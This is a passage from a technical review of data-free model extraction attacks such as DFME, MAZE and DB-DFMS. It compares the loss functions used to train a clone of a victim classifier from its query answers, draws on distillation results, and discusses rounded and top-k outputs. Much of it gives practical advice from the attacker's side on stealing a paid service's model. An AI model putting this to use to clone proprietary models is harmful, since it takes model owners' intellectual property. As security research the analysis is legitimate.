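| Loss for clone and generator | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 on recovered logits | 88.1% | 95.2% |
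| KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| l_1 on uncorrected log-probabilities | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| (Victim's own accuracy) | 95.5% | 96.2% |

With properly recovered logits, l_1 led KL by 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the clone trained with KL improved more slowly and levelled off earlier.

The third row uses the same l_1 loss but does not subtract the mean from the log-probabilities. On CIFAR-10, leaving out this step lowered the clone's accuracy by 14.9 points, to 3.5 points below that of the clone trained with KL. An l_1 distance on badly recovered logits still has a kink at zero and gradients that do not fade at the clone's logits, so these properties are not enough to make l_1 the better loss.

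The missing correction probably did damage in two ways. The uncorrected log-probabilities of the ResNet victim differ from its true logits by 4.98 on average. Over ten classes, a clone whose logits match the true ones exactly would therefore be at an l_1 distance of about 50 from the victim, even though the two models give identical probabilities. The clone has to learn this offset, and the generator can raise the distance by finding images on which the clone gets the offset wrong, whether or not the models really disagree on them. On SVHN, the same omission lowered the clone's accuracy by less than a point. The reason is unclear, though SVHN is easy enough that even noise yields a fairly good clone.

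Truong and colleagues also recorded the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the generated image. As the clone's accuracy approached the victim's, the KL gradient shrank considerably, while the l_1 gradient shrank more slowly and by less. This agrees with the claim in their Hypothesis 1 about the relative size of the two gradients. They say the shrinking gradient probably caused the lower accuracy with KL, but they call this link a hypothesis, and the curves show only that the two occurred together.

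A different experiment in the same paper better shows how much the generator's gradient matters. DFME estimates this gradient from a single random direction among the 3,072 dimensions of an image. The estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with an average cosine of about 0.014, but its sign is correct, so each step still increases the loss a little. When Truong and colleagues reversed the sign at random half of the time, the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 no longer rose above 20%, although the clone was still trained with the same loss.

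Rounding errors can flip the sign when the loss is close to zero, and KL divergence approaches zero sooner than l_1 does. If many signs were wrong late in training, the generator would have stopped finding useful images. The paper does not report how often the sign flipped.

### The clone's loss or the generator's

DFME trains the clone and the generator with the same loss, so its 11-point gain from l_1 has at least two possible explanations. The clone may learn more from each answer, or the generator may produce better queries. Separating these explanations takes four runs, one for each combination of clone loss and generator loss. Truong and colleagues ran only the two in which the losses match.

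Some of their other results point to the generator. Their tests with surrogate data all used KL, and the clones came close to the CIFAR-10 victim when the queries were suitable. On SVHN, DFME with KL reached 84.7% after two million queries, barely above the 84.1% from pure noise, so the generator seems to have contributed almost nothing there. Handwritten digits gave 89.5%, although they are not ideal queries for a victim trained on photographs of house numbers.

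However, these clones had advantages over the one in DFME. They trained on the same answers for 50 or 100 epochs, while DFME's clone sees each generated image once. The figures are also the best results over several settings, including temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and DFME's KL formula has no temperature. Better queries may explain the higher accuracy, but longer training on each answer or a higher temperature might also have contributed.

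Sanyal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the clone's loss, because the generator's loss in DFMS-SL does not use the victim's outputs. They attacked a ResNet-34 victim on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 clone, using computer-drawn shapes as proxy images. The clone reached 91.24% accuracy with l_1 on recovered logits, 2.8 points higher than the 88.40% it reached with KL.

This gap is smaller than the 11.4 points in DFME. If l_1 is worth about 3 points to the clone in both attacks, the other 8 or 9 points in DFME must have come through the generator. That is plausible and fits the explanation that Truong and colleagues give, but there are good reasons to doubt that the clone would benefit equally from l_1 in both attacks.

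For one thing, the clone in DFMS-SL had less room to improve. When trained with KL, it was already more accurate than DFME's clone trained with l_1, and only 7.1 points behind the victim. Switching to l_1 closed 40% of that gap. In DFME, the clone trained with KL was 18.8 points behind the victim, and switching to l_1 closed 61% of the gap. The two gains are much closer as shares of the gap than in percentage points.

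The clone in DFMS-SL also has a better start, because it trains for 200 epochs on a mix of proxy and generated images before the alternating loop begins. When Liu and colleagues removed the initial training of the generator and the clone, accuracy with l_1 fell from 89.6% to 84.9%. This stage therefore affected accuracy more than the choice of loss did, and it may have made up for part of KL's disadvantage. The clone's loss also somewhat changes the images the generator produces, because the generator's class-diversity loss depends on the clone's probabilities.

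### A large gap without the victim in the generator's loss

Liu and colleagues' attack, DB-DFMS, trains its generator on class diversity alone. It provides the strongest evidence against crediting the generator with most of DFME's gain. Liu and colleagues tested three losses for the clone on CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries and a 93.0%-accurate victim.

| Clone loss in DB-DFMS | Accuracy | Fidelity |
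|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 75.8% | 78.3% |
| l_2 | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| l_1 on recovered logits | 88.5% | 92.1% |

In DB-DFMS, the gap between l_1 and KL is 12.7 points, slightly more than in DFME. DB-DFMS has no game between generator and clone, so vanishing gradients in such a game cannot explain the gap. The clone's loss can affect the generator only through the class-diversity term, as in DFMS-SL. Changing the clone's loss alone can therefore produce a gain as large as the entire gain in DFME, and the small gap in DFMS-SL is little evidence of how DFME's gain divides between the clone and the generator. The generator in DFME may still have benefited from l_1, but that benefit is not needed to explain the gain.

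Most of the gap, 9.3 of the 12.7 points, lies between KL and l_2. Liu and colleagues call this loss "L2" without saying whether they squared the distance or computed it on recovered logits, as they did with l_1. If they did both, which is likely, the l_2 gradient at the clone's logits fades near a match just as the KL gradient does, and the 9.3 points must have another cause. One possible cause is that a distance on logits weights the classes more evenly. That would matter most when the generated images look nothing like the victim's training data and the top class alone carries little information. If they did not square the distance, the l_2 gradient, like the l_1 gradient, does not fade, and the result is compatible with the usual explanation.

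The table lists the four comparisons with numerical results. The last column is the fraction of the gap between the KL clone and the victim that l_1 closed.

| Attack | Data set | Does the generator's loss change too? | KL | l_1 | Gap in points | Shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, DFME | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 76.7% | 88.1% | 11.4 | 61% |
| Truong and colleagues, DFME | SVHN | Yes | 84.7% | 95.2% | 10.5 | 91% |
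| Sanyal and colleagues, DFMS-SL | CIFAR-10 | No | 88.4% | 91.2% | 2.8 | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, DB-DFMS | CIFAR-10 | No | 75.8% | 88.5% | 12.7 | 74% |

*CaBaGe* contains a less direct test, which points the other way. It shares its clone loss with its predecessor DisGUIDE when the victim returns labels, but replaces cross-entropy with squared error on recovered logits when the victim returns probabilities. The accuracy gains over DisGUIDE in the two settings therefore give a rough idea of how much the loss contributes:

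| Victim output | Gain on CIFAR-10 | Gain on CIFAR-100 | Same clone loss as DisGUIDE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.35 points | 5.73 points | Yes |
| Probabilities | 0.34 points | 6.49 points | No |

The gain with probabilities is about one point smaller than the gain with labels on CIFAR-10, and less than one point larger on CIFAR-100. It should be much larger on both if the distance on logits added ten points here. The comparison is crude, because with labels *CaBaGe* also had to discover the number of classes, and with probabilities its CIFAR-100 clone was already within two points of the victim, which limits how much any loss could add. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that cross-entropy always lowers a clone's accuracy as much as it did in DFME.

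### The disputed MAZE result

MAZE, the attack of Kariyappa and colleagues, uses KL for both the clone and the generator, so it should suffer from any weakness of KL in either role, but the reported results conflict. Kariyappa and colleagues report that their clones came close to the victims' accuracy. Truong and colleagues were refused the code, so they reimplemented MAZE from the paper's description, and their version failed badly on CIFAR-10. The table compares both results with the KL version of DFME, which also uses KL for both the clone and the generator.

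| Attack with KL for both networks | CIFAR-10 clone (victim) | SVHN clone (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| MAZE, reported by Kariyappa and colleagues | 89.85% (92.26%) | 94.32% (95.25%) |
| MAZE, reproduced by Truong and colleagues | 45.6% (95.5%) | 91.1% (96.2%) |
| DFME with KL | 76.7% (95.5%) | 84.7% (96.2%) |

Kariyappa and colleagues used 30 million queries, a ResNet-20 victim and a 22-layer Wide ResNet clone, while the DFME paper's result is for 20 million queries, a larger victim and a different clone. These differences might explain a few points, but are unlikely to explain a fall from 89.85% to 45.6%. Either the reproduction lacked something important, MAZE is very sensitive to its settings, or the original result was unusually favourable, but the two papers do not show which.

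At the larger budget of 30 million queries, DFME with l_1 reached 89.9%, or 94% of the victim's accuracy. MAZE's own figure with KL is practically the same, but it is 97% of the victim's accuracy. If the original MAZE result is right, an attacker can do about as well with KL as with l_1, provided the rest of the attack suits it. KL performs even worse than the ablation in DFME suggests if the reproduction is right instead. Within the DFME paper, the two KL attacks differ by 31 points on CIFAR-10 and their order reverses on SVHN, so the other parts of an attack can matter more than its loss.

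Later papers did not always mention the dispute. Sanyal and colleagues list MAZE at 45.6% in their comparison table but omit the 89.85% reported in the MAZE paper. A reader who saw only that table would conclude that the earlier attack, which used KL divergence, had failed.

MAZE's own experiments also bear on the vanishing gradient. Kariyappa and colleagues repeated the attack with exact gradients through the victim, which a real attacker would not have. This improved the clone's accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets and made a negligible difference at 30 million queries, so errors in the estimated gradient were not a serious obstacle to KL in their setup. They also trained the generator with plain gradient descent, which does not enlarge small gradients as Adam does. If the shrinking KL gradient were enough to stop a generator from learning, it should have stopped this one.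 This argument depends on the original numbers, so the failed reproduction also matters for the choice of loss.

A possible reason for MAZE's better results is experience replay, in which the clone trains again on stored answers from earlier queries. DFME and DB-DFMS use each answer once. For every five batches of new queries, the clone in MAZE trains on ten batches of old ones, which requires no extra queries. Kariyappa and colleagues found that replay improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

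Attacks with KL or cross-entropy have mostly done well when the clone could train on the same answers more than once (replay). This was the case in DisGUIDE, in the surrogate-data tests of Truong and colleagues and, according to its own paper, in MAZE. The large gaps in favour of l_1 come from DFME and DB-DFMS. A clone trained with KL may need more updates per answer, which would fit its slow learning curve in DFME. The reproduction of MAZE is a counterexample if it included replay, and the attacks differ in many other ways. Running DFME or DB-DFMS with and without replay, under each loss, would test this explanation.

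### Settings chosen for l_1

An ablation that changes only the loss can still be unfair, because the other settings may suit one loss better than the other. DFME estimates the generator's gradient from one random direction. Using l_1, Truong and colleagues found that the clone needed 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues, who used KL, found that fewer than ten directions reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20 million queries. The ablation in DFME ran KL in the same setting as l_1, which may have been too few directions for KL. The gap between the losses might well be smaller at ten directions.

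The clone's step size raises a similar doubt. With ten classes, the gradient of the summed l_1 distance at the logits has length √10, about 3.2, whenever all ten logits differ. The KL gradient is the difference between two probability vectors, so its length is at most √2, about 1.4, and usually much less. DFME and DB-DFMS both start the clone's step size at 0.1. Neither paper reports a separate step-size search for KL, although a larger step size could make up for part of the difference. Fang and colleagues averaged their l_1 loss over the outputs, which makes its gradient ten times shorter, and still found it best. If they computed it on logits, gradient length cannot be the only reason l_1 does better.

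Liu and colleagues also tuned the number of clone updates per generator update, using the l_1 version of their attack. Fidelity varied between 84.1% and 92.1% across ratios from 1 to 10, and was highest at 5, the ratio used in their main experiments. That eight-point range is large compared with the 13.8-point fidelity gap between KL and l_1. KL might do best at a different ratio, but they don't report tuning the ratio for KL.

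Temperature may be the most important omission. The KL formulas in DFME and DFMS-SL don't apply one to the victim's probabilities, and Liu and colleagues don't mention one. A high temperature would have made KL weight the classes much more evenly, and Truong and colleagues did try several temperatures in their surrogate-data tests. The ablations therefore compare l_1 with only one version of KL, and probably not the best one. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can be sensitive to such settings, and that their query budgets leave out the queries used to tune them. An attacker who has to try several settings on a paid service would need more queries than the ablations suggest.

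### Repeated runs, fidelity and scope

The ablations of DFME, DFMS-SL and DB-DFMS each report a single accuracy per loss, without a spread over repeated runs. Fang and colleagues repeated their main experiments five times, but do not say whether they repeated the comparison of losses. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so chance in the test set is unlikely to explain even the 2.8-point gap in DFMS-SL. Chance in training is harder to rule out. In data-free extraction, the clone's accuracy can swing by many points within a single run, as Nguyen and colleagues found with an earlier attack. The point at which the runs stopped is unlikely to explain gaps of more than ten points in two independent papers, but it could partly explain the smaller gap in DFMS-SL or the 3.4 points between l_1 and l_2 in DB-DFMS.

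Only the paper by Liu and colleagues reports fidelity for each loss. The losses rank in the same order as for accuracy, and the gap between l_1 and KL is about a point wider. The wider gap makes sense for a loss that also copies the relations between unlikely classes, although it comes from only one experiment. DFME and DFMS-SL provide no comparable evidence for an attacker who wants the clone to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

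All the ablations that report numbers use a ResNet-18 clone and victims that classify 32×32-pixel images into ten classes. The clone's architecture can matter as much as the loss. When Liu and colleagues reran DFME on CIFAR-10 with l_1 and six clone architectures, accuracy ranged from 69.9% to 88.3%. We don't know whether l_1 keeps its lead over KL with the weaker architectures. Beetham and colleagues describe data-free methods as very limited on more useful or valuable problems.

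The number of classes is the most obvious gap. Weighting all pairs of classes equally becomes a bigger drawback as the number of classes grows, so an advantage of l_1 on CIFAR-10 could shrink or reverse on a victim with 1,000 classes.

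## Distillation experiments that compare KL with distances on logits

A student in distillation, like a clone, is trained to reproduce another model's outputs. Ordinary distillation has no generator and no query budget, so an experimenter can keep the inputs, the teacher and the student fixed and change only the loss. In ablations inside attacks, changing the loss could also change the queries.

Distillation is also easier than extraction because the experimenter has the teacher's true logits and usually its training data, and often adds a loss on the true labels.

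### How temperature connects the two losses

Suppose both models' logits are divided by T before the softmax, and let C and V be the resulting softened probabilities. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the clone's logit c_i is then (C_i − V_i)/T. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, note that this gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T², and multiply the loss by T² to compensate. That gives

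T (C_i − V_i)

If T is large compared with the logits, exp(c_i/T) is close to 1 + c_i/T, so that

C_i ≈ (1 + c_i/T) / (K + Σ_j c_j/T)

and likewise for V_i. When both sets of logits sum to zero, both denominators equal K and the gradient becomes (c_i − v_i)/K. This is the gradient of squared l_2 on logits, up to a constant factor.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, drop the assumption that the logits sum to zero. Writing δ_i = c_i − v_i, and δ̄ for the plain average of these gaps over the classes, their result is equivalent to

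T² · KL → (1/2K) Σ_i (δ_i − δ̄)²

At very high temperature, KL is therefore the squared distance between centred logits. At very low temperature, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the top class, so C_i − V_i approaches +1 for the clone's top class and −1 for the victim's, or zero for every class if both models have the same top class. Kim and colleagues call the two extremes "logit matching" and "label matching".

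For the victim's answer (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the clone's (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the rescaled gradients are:

| Temperature | T (C_i − V_i) |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, −0.04, 0.04) |
| 2 | (−0.05, −0.12, 0.17) |
| 20 | (−0.11, −0.29, 0.40) |
| Infinite | (−0.11, −0.31, 0.42) |

At T = 20 every entry is already within 7% of the limit.

An attacker can use any of these temperatures, since the returned probabilities are enough to compute the softened ones. If the service has already applied a temperature T₀, the combined temperature is T₀ · T. The attacker doesn't need to know T₀, since the clone only has to reproduce the probabilities that the service returns. *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) argues more generally that teacher and student can have different temperatures, which may also vary between inputs.

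The factor T² is easy to forget. Without it, the gradient at T = 20 is 400 times smaller, and a clone trained by plain gradient descent with an unchanged step size would hardly learn. An attacker could wrongly conclude from this that high temperatures don't work.

### KL against MSE on CIFAR-100

Kim and colleagues tested the losses on CIFAR-100, training students only on the teacher's outputs, without true labels. The networks were Wide ResNets, which are named by their number of layers and then their width. The teacher was a WRN-28-4, an architecture that reached 78.88% accuracy when trained on true labels alone.

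| Student | MSE on logits | KL, T infinite | KL, T = 20 | KL, T = 3 | KL, T = 1 | True labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-2 | 75.54% | 75.51% | 75.15% | 74.24% | 72.90% | 72.68% |
| WRN-16-4 | 79.03% | 78.61% | 78.84% | 78.76% | 76.93% | 77.28% |
| WRN-28-2 | 77.28% | 76.86% | 77.28% | 76.47% | 74.88% | 75.12% |
| WRN-28-4 | 79.79% | 79.61% | 79.72% | 78.84% | 78.01% | 78.88% |
| WRN-40-6 | 80.25% | 79.80% | 79.82% | 79.94% | 79.69% | 79.11% |

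MSE is best or tied for best with every student. Its average lead is 1.9 points over KL at T = 1, but only 0.2 points over KL at T = 20. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.4 points, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. KL at a high temperature therefore performs nearly as well as MSE. The ablations in data-free attacks appear to have run KL at T = 1, so they probably overstate the advantage of l_1.

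Raising the temperature helps almost not at all when true labels have most of the weight. For the smallest student, infinite temperature beats T = 1 by 2.6 points if the student learns only from the teacher, but by only 0.4 points if the true labels make up 90% of the loss. Distillation papers that mix in true labels may therefore understate how much temperature matters to an attacker.

It is less clear why MSE should be better than KL at infinite temperature, since the two losses then differ only in how they treat the mean of the logits. Kim and colleagues observe that the student's mean logit drifts away from zero as the temperature rises, and argue that KL's lack of a penalty on the mean also stretches the representations in the penultimate layer, just before the logits. They did find larger and more widely spread representations with KL. But Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the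 connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, show that the KL gradients for the logits always sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and training with KL doesn't directly push the student to increase this shift. The mean can still drift as a side effect when the features change.

Softmax ignores the mean of the logits, so the drift cannot change a prediction. The students' predictions still differed in calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), which on the training data was 10.5% with MSE and 14.4% with KL at infinite temperature. The stretched representations may explain the difference, but so may the constant factor between the two losses, which acts like a different step size.

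### When a lower temperature is better

Hinton and colleagues point out that the loss used to train the teacher barely constrains its very negative logits, so these may be mostly noise and not worth copying. In their experiments with handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at all temperatures above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a small student should ignore some of the unlikely classes.

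The number of classes matters too. Kim and colleagues distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. KL at T = 20 gave 77.52% accuracy and MSE gave 75.84%. A ResNet-50 trained without a teacher reaches 76.28%, though that figure comes from another paper. This supports the concern that weighting all classes equally hurts accuracy when there are many of them. If the top logits are themselves around 20, a temperature of 20 is not high enough for the derivation to apply, so KL may still have given the likely classes more weight in this experiment.

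MSE also did worst with a poor teacher. After ten epochs of training on CIFAR-100, the teacher was right on only 53.77% of its training images. Its student reached 52.07% test accuracy with KL at T = 0.5, 51.36% at T = 1, 49.69% at T = 20 and 49.20% with MSE. Kim and colleagues conclude that label matching filters out the teacher's bad information. But MSE could still be the better loss for an attacker who wants fidelity, because a student that copies a poor teacher more closely should be less accurate. The paper doesn't report how often the students agreed with the teacher in this test.

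A related experiment randomly changed some of the labels in the teacher's training data. Temperatures of 1 or below gave the most accurate students, and T = 0.5 was apparently the best. MSE beat training without a teacher only when less than half of the labels were wrong. These results probably apply only weakly to extraction, because the students trained on the images whose wrong labels the teacher had memorized, and an attacker with surrogate data rarely queries those images. The experiment also tested mistakes that the victim has learned, which differ from changes that a provider makes to the outputs of a good model.

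### A data-free comparison from 2025

*Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for LiDAR-Aided Beam Tracking in MmWave Systems* (Zakeri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to data-free extraction. It trains a model to choose among 64 antenna beams from laser scans of a moving vehicle, then distills it into a student with about one twenty-third of the parameters, using only synthetic scans. The generator learns to make scans that reproduce the mean and variance of the teacher's hidden features on real data. Its loss doesn't involve the student, so the comparison isolates what the student learns from fixed answers.

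Over 20 runs, students trained with KL at T = 2 were slightly more accurate on the current beam than those trained with MSE on logits, and the two were about equal on future beams. The source of the data mattered more. With KL, the student trained on synthetic scans chose the current beam correctly 54.12% of the time, compared with 57.98% for standard distillation on real scans, which also used true labels.

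This result disagrees with DB-DFMS, where KL trailed l_2 by 9.3 points even though the generator's loss doesn't use the victim either. The beam-tracking student trained repeatedly on 5,000 stored sequences, while the clone in DB-DFMS used each answer once. Zakeri and colleagues also used Adam, which compensates for differences in gradient size, and a temperature above 1. Any of these could have removed KL's disadvantage. The experiment only partly models an attack, because its generator needs statistics from inside the teacher.

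Zakeri and colleagues favour MSE mainly because it has no temperature to tune, and *Freshness-Aware Constrained Sensing-Aided Beam Prediction with Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the same reason. An attacker who has stored the victim's answers gains little from this, because trying another temperature takes computing time but no new queries. In attacks like DFME, where the loss affects which queries are sent, each temperature would need a new run against the victim.

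### Forward and reverse KL on small probabilities

Recent papers on distillation often criticize KL for neglecting classes with small probabilities. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Divergence for Knowledge Distillation*, add reverse KL, which swaps the two models:

KL(C ‖ V) = Σ_i C_i log (C_i / V_i)

They also adjust the temperatures, and report gains of 1 to 3 points for small students on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They argue that the derivative of forward KL with respect to C_i, −V_i/C_i, vanishes as the teacher's probability V_i goes to zero. But the derivative with respect to the logit is C_i − V_i, which stays large if the clone overestimates the class, so forward KL neglects classes with small V_i only when the clone underestimates them.

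Reverse KL does not fix this. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives its gradient at the logits as

C_j ( log (C_j / V_j) − KL(C ‖ V) )

The reverse KL gradient for class j vanishes when the clone's probability C_j is near zero. Suppose there are two classes, and the victim gives the rare one 0.01 while the clone gives it 0.0001. The forward gradient for the rare class is −0.0099 and the reverse gradient is −0.0005. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the clone overestimates the class, the forward gradient is 0.0099 and the reverse gradient is 0.046. Reverse KL therefore helps to remove excess probability, but is worse than forward KL at adding missing probability. Raising the temperature helps with both, and in the high-temperature limit the two directions of KL become the same loss.

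*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL on a language model with 3 billion parameters. On news facts that the model did not know beforehand, forward KL gave 38.00% accuracy and reverse KL gave 11.00%. The gap was smaller on tool use, where the model started at 34.02% and reached 66.30% with forward KL and 55.67% with reverse KL. This is expected from the gradients, because a student that gives the right answer almost no probability learns very slowly from reverse KL. A clone that starts without the victim's knowledge has the same problem.

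Forward KL has a side effect on confidence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) proves that it makes the student's output more uncertain than the teacher's if the student can rescale its last layer. At convergence, multiplying all the student's logits by a factor near 1 cannot lower the loss. Averaged over the training inputs, this requires

Σ_i V_i c_i = Σ_i C_i c_i

The cross-entropy loss is log Σ_j exp(c_j) minus the left side, and the student's entropy is log Σ_j exp(c_j) minus the right side, so the two are equal on average. Since the cross-entropy is also the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by the average remaining KL. Squared l_2 has a similar effect, because the same rescaling argument shows that the student's logit vectors are on average no longer than the teacher's. The attacker can correct the confidence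 afterwards by multiplying the clone's logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change its top class.

A different part of KL is lost when the attacker sees only the victim's k most likely classes and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over them. Let a be the victim's total probability for these classes and b the clone's. *RELAY* (2026) splits the full KL into three parts:

KL between (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b) + a · KL within the k classes + (1 − a) · KL within the rest

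The rescaled loss keeps only the KL within the k classes. If the victim outputs (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the attacker sees only the first two probabilities, and the clone outputs (0.50, 0.05, 0.45), the rescaled loss is zero although the full KL is 0.54. Merging the missing classes into one, as described earlier, also keeps the part of the full KL that compares a with b.

### Total variation and logit distances in language models

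Work on language models has compared more losses than work on images. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposed total variation, half the l_1 distance on probabilities, alongside KL and reverse KL. Kim, Shin and colleagues tested these losses and several others in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025). They distilled GPT-2 from 1.5 billion to 0.1 billion parameters on instructions, and Gemma from 7 billion to 2 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples per task.

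ROUGE-L, the measure in two of the columns below, is the overlap between the student's text and a reference answer, so higher is better.

| Loss | Instructions (ROUGE-L) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Arithmetic (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 16.68 | 35.02 | 24.03% |
| Reverse KL | 18.88 | 0.00 | 0.00% |
| Total variation | 19.97 | 27.49 | 0.00% |
| Squared l_2 on logits, weighted by the student's probabilities | 20.39 | 0.00 | 0.00% |
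| Concrete Score Distillation | 20.65 | 35.67 | 25.78% |
| (Teacher) | 22.99 | 37.09 | 60.27% |

KL was the worst of these losses on instructions, but on the small data sets it was far better than reverse KL, total variation and the weighted squared distance. Kim, Shin and colleagues suspect that the losses that failed make the student concentrate on a few likely outputs, and that with little data these can be the wrong ones. The experiment on small data sets is closer to the situation of an attacker with a small budget. Overlap with a reference measures the quality of the text, not how closely the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

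Total variation worked well on instructions, whereas Anshumann and colleagues reported an infinite loss for l_1. Pretraining might explain the difference, because a student that starts from a pretrained model already gives plausible tokens some probability, so the softmax would damp the gradient less.

The weights in the squared distance had a large effect. With equal weights on all tokens, its score on instructions fell from 20.39 to 8.63, about half of KL's score. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and only 0.0023% of the teacher's probabilities were above 0.01, or roughly one token per position. Equal weights therefore train the student almost entirely on tokens that neither model would produce. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities lowered the score further, to 0.09, presumably because the loss then doesn't stop the student from overestimating tokens that the teacher considers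 unlikely. Weighting by the student's probabilities penalizes the student as soon as it overestimates a token.

The paper's method, Concrete Score Distillation, compares the differences between logits for all pairs of tokens, so a constant shift doesn't affect the loss. Its success also depended on the weights. The version in the table's first column, which takes both weights from the student, scored zero on arithmetic. The version that succeeded on the small data sets weights one token of each pair by the teacher's probabilities and the other by the student's.

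*KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) recommends a mixture of forward and reverse KL, but its main comparison also changes which internal activations the student copies, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. An attacker also has no access to those activations.

Most of these losses also need more information than language-model services usually return. Reverse KL, for instance, needs the victim's probability for every token the clone might produce, whereas sampled text is enough to train with forward KL.

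### Using these results with surrogate data

The link between KL and squared l_2 is algebraic and needs only the recovered logits, so it applies to surrogate photographs as well as training images. How much an attacker gains from a high temperature depends on the victim's confidence. On an answer such as (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001), typical of a training image, KL at T = 1 gives the pair of unlikely classes 0.009% of the total weight. On a less confident answer to an unfamiliar image, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the same pair gets 11%. An attacker with surrogate data should therefore gain less from temperature than Kim, Oh and colleagues did, if the victim is less confident on those data.

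The gaps in DFME and DB-DFMS are nevertheless several times larger than the gap on CIFAR-100. The victims may have been very confident on the generated images, or training with KL may have been slower because each answer was used only once. Another possible cause is the kink in l_1, which the CIFAR-100 experiments cannot test because they use squared l_2.

Unfamiliar inputs also make the small logits less reliable. The results with small students, a poor teacher and 1,000 classes all suggest that KL at a moderate temperature is then a better choice than MSE. An attacker can keep some of the victim's answers out of training and pick the temperature that gives the clone the highest fidelity on them, although the best temperature on surrogate data may not be the best on the victim's real task.

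Surrogate data may also contain no examples of some of the victim's classes. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training digits and trained it on the teacher's soft labels for the rest. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because it had learned too low a bias for that class. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced these errors to 14. A student trained only on 7s and 8s misclassified 47.3% of the test digits, or 13.2% after a similar correction. Both corrections were tuned on the test set, which an attacker doesn't have. A distance on logits might learn the bias better because it weights all classes equally, even those with tiny probabilities, but Hinton and colleagues don't report trying this.

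## Tests with labels only, and with rounded or perturbed outputs

In most of these distillation experiments, the students learned from exact, complete outputs. A service can instead round or perturb its probabilities, withhold most of them, or return only the top class. These changes affect the losses differently because cross-entropy uses the victim's probabilities directly, while a distance on recovered logits uses their logarithms.

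### Rounded probabilities

Rounding to two decimals turns a probability of 0.014 into 0.01, which shifts its logarithm by log 1.4, or about 0.34. It turns 0.004 into 0.00, which has no finite logarithm. In both cases, the cross-entropy target moves by 0.004. In general, a small error e in a probability V changes the cross-entropy gradient by about e, but changes the recovered log-probability by about e/V.

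Suppose the victim's true answer is (0.962, 0.020, 0.014, 0.004) and the service returns (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.00). The attacker has to replace the zero with a small number before taking logarithms. The table gives the resulting error in each centred logit.

| Replacement for the zero | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 0.80 |
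| 0.001 | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.09 | −0.96 | 1.91 |
| 0.000001 | +2.16 | +2.16 | +1.82 | −6.14 | 12.27 |

The last column is also the l_1 loss of a clone that matches the victim perfectly. Subtracting the mean spreads the error to class 1, although rounding barely changed its probability. Every logit is off by some amount, so the l_1 gradient pushes the clone away from the right answer at full strength, whichever replacement the attacker chooses. The cross-entropy gradient at the same clone is about (−0.008, 0.000, 0.004, 0.004). Rounding still affects cross-entropy a little, because the returned numbers sum to 0.99 and the clone moves towards (0.970, 0.020, 0.010, 0), which is slightly overconfident.

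Rounding removes even more information from very confident answers. If a ten-class victim gives its top class more than 0.995, rounding to two decimals returns 1.00 and nine zeros, which is a hard label. Replacing each zero with ε gives logits that correspond to a top probability of 1/(1 + 9ε), or 0.991 for ε = 0.001. The training target's confidence then depends only on the attacker's choice of ε.

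KL at a high temperature has the same weakness as a distance on logits. At T = 20, the true four-class answer softens to (0.29, 0.24, 0.24, 0.22), but the rounded one softens to (0.38, 0.31, 0.30, 0), because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Softening thus increases the error in the last entry from 0.004 to 0.22. Behrens and Zdeborová's student models, which were mostly trained at this temperature, performed much worse when even the smallest entry of each soft label was set to zero. The high temperatures that worked well with complete answers on CIFAR-100 may therefore be a poor choice with coarse ones.

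Finer rounding mostly removes the problem. With six decimals, the error is at most 0.0000005, which shifts the logarithm of a probability of 0.00001 by no more than about 0.05. These figures are calculations for single answers. Over many images, upward and downward rounding errors partly cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, but probabilities rounded to zero are always too low.

### Only the top few probabilities

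A service that returns only the k most likely of K classes leaves K − k logarithms missing, and the attacker needs all of them to compute the mean that centres the logits. An obvious way to fill them in is to divide the remaining probability equally. This introduces a predictable bias, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The missing classes' recovered logits are then too high on average, and subtracting the mean makes every returned class's logit too low by

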